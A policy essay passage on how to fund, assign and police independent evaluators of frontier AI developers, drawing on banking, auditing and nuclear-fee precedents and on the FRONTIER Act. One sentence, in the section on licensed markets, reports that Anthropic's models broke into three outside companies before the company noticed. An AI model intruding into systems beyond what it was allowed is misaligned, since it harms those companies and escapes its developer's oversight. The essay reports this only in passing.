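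Another possibility is to assign evaluators to risks instead of companies. Evaluator 3 could examine biological risks at developers A, B, C and E, and another evaluator would cover D. Evaluator 3 could then compare developers, which an evaluator confined to one company cannot do. But covering four risks at five developers takes 20 assignments instead of five, each with its own security checks and legal terms. Developers also already worry that reviewers will carry secrets to rivals.

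A combination of methods would probably work best for a pool this small. The assigning body would publish its rules on skills and conflicts, list every assignment of evaluators to developers that satisfied them, and draw one at random for a term of two or three years. A regulator could overrule the draw, but only if it published its reason. Evaluators could decline a job in writing, as under the Franken plan. Developers could object to a conflict of interest or a security risk, but someone else would decide whether the objection was sound. Letting developers veto individual members of an evaluator's staff would give them back much of their power to choose the evaluator.

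Developers could still hire extra evaluators, and banning this would prevent useful work. The Franken plan's labelling rule would help, because each report could show who picked its author.

The developer must also be unable to opt out of the arrangement altogether. Plants in Gujarat that filed no audit risked losing their water and electricity, yet between 26 and 36 per cent of each group filed nothing in a given year. At the end of 2026, AI developers face no such penalty. They could agree by contract to accept any evaluator an outside body assigned, but a company that disliked the result could let the contract lapse.

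## Choosing where the money comes from

A body that assigns evaluators to developers still needs money to pay the evaluators, and anyone who can cut that money has some power over their work. The money can come from six main sources.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer under examination | The evaluator softens its work to keep the contract |
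| Voluntary pooled fund | Any large contributor | A company that dislikes the findings stops paying |
| Compulsory levy | Whoever approves the budget | The payers lobby for a smaller budget |
| Legislative appropriation | The legislature and the government of the day | The money comes late, or shrinks when attention moves elsewhere |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | There is too little money, and some donors have a stake in AI |
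| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer ignores losses above the limit of its policy |

### Direct payment

Direct payment requires only an agreement between a developer and its evaluator, with no new law or institution. It can raise a lot of money quickly, and the company that creates a risk pays to have that risk examined.

Under several American proposals, AI developers would typically choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, describes plans for governments to license these bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers against public safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain an IVO. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that lets the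 state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered developers protection from liability failed this session.

OpenAI's own proposal is looser. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence or have to follow the financial independence rules that come with one. Fathom is a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it has a rival plan to promote.

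Most of the evidence on direct payment is unfavourable. It includes the rating agencies, the ordinary audits in Gujarat, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. The best argument for direct payment is efficiency. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, from aircraft certification to online platforms. It describes auditors chosen by the firm they examine as flexible but inclined to be lenient so that they will be chosen again. Flexibility matters most in an industry with many firms and modest risks. Frontier AI has few firms and potentially severe risks, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave governance audits and simpler tests to a supervised private market. Their study shows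 who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work.

### A voluntary pooled fund

In a pooled fund, several developers pay into one account and an independent body pays the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculate that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would select and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and each evaluator would have to stop assessing a given company after a set period.

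The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would provide the first money and bring the founding members together. That is a practical way to start, but it gives the developers a good deal of influence over the fund's rules before any evaluator has been hired. The fund would also have to count rented computing in its formula, because a developer that rents its computers has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if both train equally powerful models.

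Koivula and Tlaie's main precedent is encouraging. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices, among other things. A boiler explosion could ruin the factory owner who neglected the boiler, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on strangers, so developers have less reason to keep paying for strict inspections.

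A contributor that dislikes an evaluator's report can leave the fund, or threaten to leave unless the fund hires a more lenient evaluator. Pooling therefore moves some of the pressure from the evaluator to the fund's managers. The Gujarat pool avoided this problem because the researchers, not the factories, supplied its money.

### A levy on listed companies

A law can stop contributors from leaving. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies provide most of its money through a charge that PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* describes as compulsory, and stockbrokers pay a smaller part.

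Each company's share depends on its market value:

*company's fee = total fee × company's average market value ÷ total market value of all payers*

In 2026 listed companies owe a total of $280.3 million, split by market value. If their combined value were $60 trillion, a company worth $600 billion would owe 1 per cent of the fees, or $2.8 million. Companies worth $75 million or less generally owe nothing, and investment funds are charged on a tenth of their value. Because the values come from commercial market data, companies have little to dispute, although they can petition for a correction.

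A company that doesn't pay the fee breaks the law and owes 6 per cent interest. According to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's auditor also may not, with narrow exceptions, sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it has paid both. Listed companies need that opinion, so refusing to pay would cost them far more than the fee.

No single company can put much financial pressure on the PCAOB. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the board notified more than 8,500 companies of their fees in the first year. The 1,000 largest paid 87 per cent of the total, or less than 0.1 per cent each on average. The companies that pay are also separate from the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects. An AI levy would probably lack both advantages, because a handful of developers would pay for their own examination.

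The pressure on the PCAOB comes through its budget, which the SEC must approve. The process for the 2026 budget ran from March 2025 to January 2026 and involved an outline, guidance from the SEC, a preliminary budget, a formal response, the board's vote and the SEC's decision. The approved budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* attributes the cuts to SEC pressure and reports that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 during the year. In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the 2027 budget will be about an eighth smaller than the 2025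 budget.

These cuts aren't necessarily a sign of capture. An SEC official said in a statement published by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, that the levy "functions as a tax" and that the SEC's oversight, including its budget review, was a crucial check on the board's power. A body that can charge companies whatever it likes does need a check. But the SEC's power over the budget would also let a government hostile to strict auditing weaken the PCAOB without changing any of its rules.

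The levy does not fully protect the PCAOB from the federal budget either. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that automatic federal spending cuts required the board to hold back $20.6 million, although the board receives no taxpayer money. A lapse in government funding in autumn 2025 also delayed the SEC's response to the board's preliminary budget.

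### How Fannie Mae used its regulator's budget

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) shows how a compulsory fee can fail. It could charge Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only what Congress approved each year. For fiscal 2008 that was $66.0 million (OFHEO 2008), or about $15 for every $1 million of the two companies' debts and mortgage securities, which had totaled $4.3 trillion two years earlier. OTS collected roughly $155 for every $1 million of thrift assets in 2007. OFHEO could manage with less because it examined only two companies, but a roughly tenfold difference is very large.

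Late budgets did harm even when nobody intended it. When Congress has not passed a budget, it usually funds agencies temporarily at the previous year's level. In January 2004, just after Freddie Mac's accounting scandal, OFHEO was starting to review Fannie Mae's accounts. Its director, Armando Falcon, told a House committee that these stopgap budgets had kept him from hiring the forensic accountants he needed (Government Executive, 2004). He warned that a longer freeze would force him to reduce oversight.

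Fannie Mae then deliberately tried to use OFHEO's budget against the agency. In September 2004 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $51.21 million for OFHEO and tried to use the money to force the White House to replace Falcon, the agency's director, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration’s Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004). OFHEO (2006) later found that the idea came from Fannie Mae, and that its senior managers had told their lobbyists to seek language in a spending bill that would cut the agency's money until it had a new director. OFHEO also found that the lobbyists were told to get Congress to request an investigation of how the agency was conducting its examination.

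They got help from Senator Kit Bond of Missouri, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OFHEO's budget. CFO's *Fannie Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) reported that he twice asked for such an investigation in 2004.

OFHEO was not a neutral source, since it was describing its own opponent, but its inquiry drew on nearly 8 million pages of documents. The campaign failed to stop the examination. OFHEO found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion, and in 2006 it fined the company $400 million, about six times OFHEO's yearly budget.

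The next director, James Lockhart, thought the damage had come earlier. In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010), he told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the companies' strong relationship with Congress had held back OFHEO's early growth, which may have contributed to the accounting scandals. He said money was less of a problem in his own time, but the freeze at the start of each budget year made it almost impossible to fill every post. He also stressed problems that money would not have solved, such as capital requirements fixed by law at very low levels.

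Congress removed the yearly approval in July 2008, when it replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Weiss (2009), in *GSE Regulatory Reform*, explains that the new agency sets and collects its own assessments, as bank supervisors do. The agency can also charge a company more if the company's condition calls for closer examination. OFHEO had long argued for the change, saying that yearly appropriations made it hard to plan ahead or respond to sudden problems.

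The reform makes sense, but the government took control of both companies less than six weeks later, and the new agency was soon running the firms it was supposed to supervise. We therefore don't know how well an independent budget would have protected the agency from Fannie Mae at the height of its influence.

### Nuclear fees and the European platform fee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress set the budget for fiscal 2026 at $971.5 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, about $152.6 million of this is exempt from fees, which leaves $818.9 million, or 84 per cent, for the industry to pay.

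The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of fee. A company that requests a service, such as a review of a reactor design, pays for the work by the hour, now at $337. Annual fees on licence holders cover the costs that the hourly fees do not, and an operating power reactor owes $5.554 million a year. If one reactor closes, the NRC still needs to recover the same total, so the others pay more. An AI evaluator could likewise charge a developer by the hour for testing a particular model and charge a yearly fee to pay for staff and research.

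The fee rules can also affect how thoroughly the NRC works. In 2026 it introduced fixed caps on its hourly charges, as a presidential order had directed. The NRC said the caps would make costs more predictable and the agency more efficient (NRC 2026). But if a safety review runs past the cap, someone other than the applicant has to pay for the extra hours. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours new reactors and supports fee reform, opposed caps on licensing work that requires a final safety evaluation and doubted they would make the NRC more efficient.

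The European Union's Digital Services Act is the nearest precedent for charging a few giant technology companies. Each year the European Commission charges large platforms and search engines enough to cover its estimated costs of supervising them, which were about €45 million in the first round. The fee does not cover the platforms' private auditors. The Commission divides the total mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. Meta objected to this because a company that makes no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, and the profitable ones pay more.

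Meta and TikTok both sued over their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees. The Commission had put its method for counting users in the individual decisions. The court held that this method was an essential part of the calculation and belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule. The court did not object to the idea of a fee, and it left the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

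Two details of this case matter for AI. A cap based on profit could let some leading developers pay nothing, because they still lose money. Legislators should also write the method of measurement into the law or a formal rule from the start, because a company with good lawyers will look for flaws in any formula.

### Legislative appropriation

If a legislature pays evaluators from general taxes, developers cannot withhold the money. The government can employ the evaluators itself, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, or hire private ones. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing in industries such as nuclear security and aviation, where failures could be catastrophic and auditors need sensitive information to check a firm's claims. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

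The weakness of government funding is that politicians can keep evaluators short of money for years before anyone notices, as the White House and Congress did with the Bank Board's examiners in the 1980s. A government may prefer not to examine its country's AI companies too closely if it wants them to beat foreign rivals.

A government that hires private evaluators must also decide what to pay them for. Bova (2024) argues in *Both eyes open* that paying them for each problem they find could destroy the market for good evaluators. In the paper's mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, good auditors cost more to run, and the government cannot tell them from bad ones. The companies can tell, and some behave safely only when the auditor is good.

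Under a reward for each unsafe company caught, the incentives then work against the good auditors:

1. An auditor invests in better tests.
2. The companies it examines behave more safely because they expect to be caught.
3. The auditor finds fewer problems and earns less.
4. It stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks.

Bova recommends paying auditors unless there is evidence that they missed something they should have caught. This rewards deterrence, but it depends on a second check for missed problems, like the one the Gujarat researchers used. The scheme's benefits were also weaker in a version of the model with only about ten AI companies, and there are fewer frontier developers than that.

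### Philanthropy

Philanthropy has supported much of the field so far because donations can pay for evaluators before any law or levy exists. Donors also have no licence or contract to offer a developer.

Philanthropy doesn't raise much money. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the work ahead.

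Like Transluce, AVERI has taken donations from employees of AI companies, though not from executives. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, would benefit commercially if insurers came to rely on audits. Brundage welcomes the employees' money because they are "people who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right about them, but a fall in AI share prices would make these donors poorer while also putting developers under pressure to cut corners.

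### Insurers

LawAI's essay argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own IVOs, because an insurer would lose its own money if the evaluators it relied on were too lenient. That would make the insurer a rough equivalent of the FDIC. It could hire evaluators to assess the risk.

An insurer may also pay for precautions that no single company would. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the street has a financial reason to count that benefit and the house's owner doesn't. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from safety research that helped all of them.

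An insurer has no reason to spend more on evaluation than it expects evaluation to save it in claims. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $1 billion, thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay all of it, and expects good evaluation to halve that chance. Evaluation would then save it $5 million a year on average. To justify spending $40 million a year on the same assumptions, it would have to cover the developer for up to $8 billion.

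The largest possible losses far exceed what an insurer would cover. If an engineered epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, an insurer with an $8 billion policy would pay less than 1 per cent of it. An insurer has no more reason than the developer to prevent losses beyond its policy limit or its own capital. AIG similarly promised to cover losses through its credit default swaps and needed a government rescue.

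Rare losses are also very hard to price. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, ten years will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent of the time if the chance is 0.1 per cent. An insurer could therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about which estimate is right, although the fair premium differs by a factor of ten. Insurers of AI models would have even less evidence, because the models change much faster than once a decade.

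Cyber insurance had a milder version of this problem. LawAI explains that companies often kept attacks secret to protect their reputations, so insurers could not tell how common or costly the attacks were. Attackers also kept changing their methods. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and notes that insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. They put a price on bad security but did little to improve security. CSIS thinks insurers now have the same difficulty with AI, because they cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist.

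AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If so, insurers cannot be the first to fund evaluators, though they could do so later.

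Liability insurance also pays out only when the developer is liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that, under current American law, a victim must generally show that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in AI are well established, so an insurer could expect to avoid paying many claims and would have less reason to pay for evaluation, unless legislators made developers liable for more.

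One way around the problem of size is to turn to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a separate account and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined kind of disaster occurs, they lose the money. A regulator could require every frontier developer to issue such bonds. Investors would want good evaluations before buying, but they would face the same lack of data as insurers.

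The other is a public scheme. Trout (2024) proposes that a government agency charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk and computing power. The fees would help pay independent experts to model risks and research safety. This is more like a levy than private insurance, and it would lose the main attraction of insurance, which is that a private company has its own capital at stake.

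### Dividing $200 million between five developers

A compulsory levy looks like the best of the six options for routine evaluation, provided it has a sensible formula and a way to deal with refusal. Suppose a public body needs $200 million a year to evaluate five developers. At AVERI's planned cost per person, this would pay for about 430 people, which fits the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues expected. The revenue and computing figures below are invented.

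| Developer | AI revenue ($bn) | Share of revenue | Levy by revenue ($m) | Share of computing power | Levy by computing power ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% | 80 | 25% | 50 |
| B | 45 | 30% | 60 | 15% | 30 |
| C | 30 | 20% | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| D | 12 | 8% | 16 | 30% | 60 |
| E | 3 | 2% | 4 | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |

Developer D trains very large models but sells little, perhaps because it uses them internally or gives them away. It pays $16 million under the first formula and $60 million under the second. Computing power is probably the better guide to how much evaluation a developer needs, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. But revenue is easier to verify, at least at companies that sell only AI. A company that also sells advertising or phones could argue for years about which revenue counts. Developers could also dispute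 what counts as computing power, such as whether to include the computers that answer customers' questions, and they hold most of the records. A formula that used the average of the two shares would reduce the gain from manipulating either figure, but both would need checking.

Now suppose that the largest payer refuses. The body can cut its spending or ask the others to make up the difference.

| | Levy by revenue | Levy by computing power |
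|---|---|---|
| Developer that refuses | A | D |
| Money lost | $80m | $60m |
| Money left | $120m | $140m |
| Increase for each of the others if they cover the loss | 67% | 43% |
| Largest bill after the increase | $100m (B) | $71.4m (A) |

Under the revenue formula, cutting the budget by 40 per cent would punish the evaluators, and raising B's bill from $60 million to $100 million would give B a reason to refuse to pay as well. A voluntary fund could therefore collapse after one contributor leaves.

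Even so, a voluntary fund puts less pressure on an individual evaluator than direct payment does. Suppose a strict report makes developer A 10 percentage points more likely to stop paying. An evaluator with a $40 million annual contract from A would expect to lose $4 million a year. If A instead paid $80 million a year into a fund that supported five evaluators equally, the fund would expect to lose $8 million a year, or $1.6 million per evaluator. The fund's managers would have more to lose than any one evaluator, so they may be the ones who start to prefer lenient reports.

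A compulsory levy needs a penalty the largest developer would notice. Interest at the PCAOB's rate of 6 per cent would add $4.8 million a year to A's unpaid $80 million, which is trivial for a company with $60 billion in revenue. The PCAOB's stronger sanction works because a listed company needs its auditor's signature. Refusing to evaluate a developer that has not paid would work only if the developer needed the evaluation, for example because the law barred it from releasing a new model without one. Otherwise, a developer could avoid evaluation by not paying.

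The body could also build an $80 million reserve, enough to replace the largest payment for a year while it goes to court. Collecting this over four years would add 10 per cent to every developer's bill.

OFHEO's experience is a good reason not to let a legislature vote on the evaluator's total budget every year, and the PCAOB's suggests that approval by another agency is only partial protection. The law could instead fix the first year's budget, increase it by a published formula, and require a full review every five years, with public accounts in between. The formula might set the budget too high or too low, but developers would have a chance to lobby for a smaller one only once every five years instead of every year.

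## Stopping developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator

A levy can secure evaluators' income, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can still look for a lenient one. Under the leading American proposals, developers would choose and hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), and in most versions they would also pay it.

### The case for a licensed market

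In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The regulators would devise their own methods and compete for clients.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, later proposed a voluntary version called private governance. A developer that accepted private oversight would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. According to LawAI, Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, and Fathom based its model legislation on this version.

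Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the people who build it, and that a detailed rule may be out of date within a year. The government can still decide what result it wants and let specialists work out how to test for it. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead of fixed rules. An IVO that found a better test could adopt it without waiting for a new law.

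A legal requirement would also create steady demand for experts outside the developers. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is now inside AI companies. It also notes that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed. The public heard about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

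These are good arguments for licensing evaluators and giving them a legal right of access, which today's evaluators lack, but weaker arguments for letting developers choose their evaluator. Competition improves verification only if the customers want better verification, and a developer may prefer an IVO that is quick, cheap and easy to satisfy. Banks also had to have a supervisor but could choose which one, and this led to what Burns called "competition in laxity".

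Supporters can reply that an IVO has more to lose than OTS did. OTS kept its legal role for years while the largest thrift it supervised made bad loans, whereas a government could withdraw a lenient IVO's licence. Whether that threat would work depends on how the law defines failure and who checks for it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the state measures

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

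The table compares the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Connecticut's pilot as first set out in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Any developer that volunteers |
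| Who selects the IVO | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays the IVO | Not specified | Not specified |
| Conflicts of interest | Later regulations must ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry | Each applicant proposes its own policy |
| Acceptable risk | The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Each applicant proposes its own definition |
| Loss of licence | Compulsory on any of six grounds, including lost independence and outdated methods | At the state's discretion, on grounds that include ineffective or misleading verification |

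The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) later moved the pilot into *Public Act No. 26-100*, with provisions it describes as "substantially similar". Under the first version, the pilot would run from July 2027 to June 2030. A developer could use its certificate as evidence when a private party sued it over injury or property damage, but not if it had misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

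The other two state measures did less. California's failed bill, SB 813, would have protected only developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether an IVO framework was feasible. It contains no rules on how IVOs are chosen or paid, or on conflicts of interest.

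The FRONTIER Act sets stricter financial rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an auditor to check each year whether they follow their published safety plans. The developer may pay this auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not set these limits for IVOs, although they have the harder job of judging whether the safety plan is good enough. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the IVOs' conflict-of-interest rules.

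The bill's safety standard also leaves a lot of room for leniency. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent would count $40 billion in expected harm and pass the model, while one that puts it at 6 per cent would count $60 billion and fail it. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so a developer could look for an IVO that tends towards low estimates of the risk or optimistic estimates of the benefits.

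### Would an IVO lose its licence for leniency?

The FRONTIER Act has some good protections against softened reports. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't remove a criticism before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate.

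Under the bill, an IVO would also lose its licence if the models it verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to put problems in writing. OTS's examiners did that at Washington Mutual too, but the bill would make written findings harder to ignore.

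The government still has to find out that a model was unsafe, and it can't wait for a disaster. Suppose a lenient IVO has five clients, and its leniency raises each client's yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5 to 1 per cent. There would still be a 78 per cent chance of no disaster at any of them in five years, in which case the IVO's record would look excellent.

The bill lets the government check an IVO's findings sooner by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" them, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require these assessments regularly, and an understaffed office might seldom order them.

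Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection has a practical purpose, because no evaluator could pay for a catastrophe and few would accept the work if they might have to. Still, it means a careless IVO would risk its licence but very little money.

Withdrawing a licence may also be difficult if there are few IVOs. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, instead of indicting it over illegal tax shelters, partly because an indictment might have destroyed the firm. A government with three IVOs might hesitate to close one. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* cautions against assuming there will be enough qualified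 AI auditors for the audits that new policies require.

### How banking restricted its exits

Bank regulators tried to limit charter switching soon after the financial crisis. In July 2009 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies coordinate, issued its *Statement on Regulatory Conversions*. Regulators were to accept a change only for legitimate business reasons and to refuse one while a serious enforcement action was pending. A bank that switched would keep its existing ratings and any corrective programme, so it could not escape them by moving to a more lenient agency.

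Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act put a similar restriction into law in 2010. A bank cannot change charter while it is under a formal order, or a memorandum of understanding, about a significant supervisory matter. It can still switch if the new regulator sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days.

The Act also covers banks that try to switch regulators before an order is issued. A bank must send a copy of its application to both regulators. Its current regulator has 30 days to warn the other about any proceedings likely to lead to an order soon, and must share what it knows.

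These rules would have reduced OTS's reasons to be lenient with Washington Mutual. Under the earlier formula, strictness reduces fee income only if it makes the client more likely to leave. If section 612 had been in force, a formal order about the thrift's lending would have made it harder for the thrift to leave, which would have helped OTS keep its fees.

But the restriction applies only once a supervisor has acted or is about to. OTS took no such action over Washington Mutual's lending in 2005 and 2006, so under these rules the thrift could still have left while OTS examiners were criticising it. The rules would probably not have kept Countrywide at the OCC either, unless an order was already on the way. It is also hard to tell how well the rules have worked since, because a bank that expects a refusal is unlikely to apply.

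### Rules for changing evaluator

The FRONTIER Act has no rule about changing IVOs. A developer could receive a damaging report in January and hire another IVO in February, as long as it always had one under contract. The government would have the old report, but the new IVO would have no duty to follow up on it.

Financial auditing offers two precedents. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must publicly disclose within four business days whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also disclose any serious disagreements with the auditor from the last two financial years, and ask the old auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. In the European Union, a company can dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting.

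Four rules for AI evaluators follow from these precedents.

| Rule | Main precedent | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No change while a serious finding is open | Dodd-Frank Act | Leave before the finding becomes official |
| The new evaluator gets the old one's full file | Dodd-Frank Act | Keep the best evidence out of the file by calling it a trade secret |
| Both sides explain the change in public | Rules for listed companies | Persuade the old evaluator to agree to a bland statement |
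| No evaluator may work below a common minimum | Federal rules for insured banks | Look for leniency on matters the minimum does not cover |

The ban on changing evaluators needs limits, because it gives an evaluator some power over its client. An evaluator that wanted to keep a lucrative contract could refuse to close a finding or keep demanding more tests. A developer could also be stuck with an evaluator that was not very good. The government should therefore be able to close a finding or approve a change of evaluator, and it should have a deadline for deciding. Thirty days, as in the Dodd-Frank Act, seems reasonable.

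A developer that wants to leave could then follow a fixed procedure:

1. It tells the government that it wants to change, and why.
2. The old evaluator lists its open findings and any it is still investigating.
3. The government approves the change, refuses it or sets conditions.
4. The new evaluator receives the file and takes over every open finding.
5. Both evaluators and the developer publish their explanations.

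The new evaluator might still close the old findings without much thought. It should have to give the government written reasons for each finding it closes, so that officials can look for evaluators that regularly dismiss their predecessors' criticisms. One dismissal might be a fair correction, but a long series would suggest that developers were hiring the evaluator to do this.

Congress may not need to change the bill much to get these rules. IVOs and developers would already have to keep complete reports and supporting material for five years, so a file would exist. The Department of Commerce could also make any other rules "reasonably necessary" for overseeing IVOs, which probably covers developers switching between them. Putting the rules in the law would be safer, since a later government could repeal a regulation more easily.

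None of this stops a developer that resents a strict evaluator from waiting until it has fixed the last problem the evaluator found and then hiring another. The delay weakens the threat of losing the contract, but the threat would disappear only if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator.

### A minimum that no evaluator can undercut

A common minimum matters more than the other rules because it limits what a developer can gain by switching evaluators. If every IVO had to run the same tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and use the same pass mark, a developer whose model failed at one IVO would have no reason to try another.

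Connecticut instead lets each organization applying to be an IVO propose the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable and the measurements it will use. The state then agrees minimum auditing standards with each IVO separately. This could produce useful experiments in a small voluntary pilot, but it could also leave IVOs with different definitions of what is safe. If their certificates look alike to customers and juries, developers would have a good reason to choose the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem better because it requires regulations that set minimum requirements for every assessment.

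But it will be hard to write a good minimum. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about the key risks. If the minimum were detailed, IVOs could also stop doing anything beyond it, because their competitors would not have to do more. A detailed minimum would also bring back the outdated rules that supporters of a licensed market want to avoid.

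The government could instead compare how strict the IVOs are in practice. American medical laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents they do not know, and a laboratory that keeps getting them wrong can lose permission to run the test. A government could give every IVO the same model with planted faults and the same fictional safety plan, then compare their verdicts. An IVO that missed faults the others found would be either lenient or incompetent, and developers should not be able to hire it.

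This would work without waiting for a disaster, and it would leave IVOs free to use their own methods. Its main weakness is that an IVO might recognise the exercise and work harder than usual. It also cannot reproduce the pressure from a real client with a large contract to renew, so the government would still need to recheck some of the IVOs' ordinary work.

### The cost of having only one evaluator

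The simplest way to stop developers from shopping around is to have a single evaluator for all of them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had only one possible supervisor, but that did not protect the supervisor from their influence in Congress. A single AI evaluator could also hold up every new model if it was slow, and its mistakes would affect every developer at once. If it became lenient, there would be no other evaluator whose reports might reveal this.

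The FRONTIER Act could create this situation by accident. The largest developers must hire an IVO within a year after the government licenses the first one able to take clients. If no other IVO has a licence by that deadline, they will all have to use the same one.

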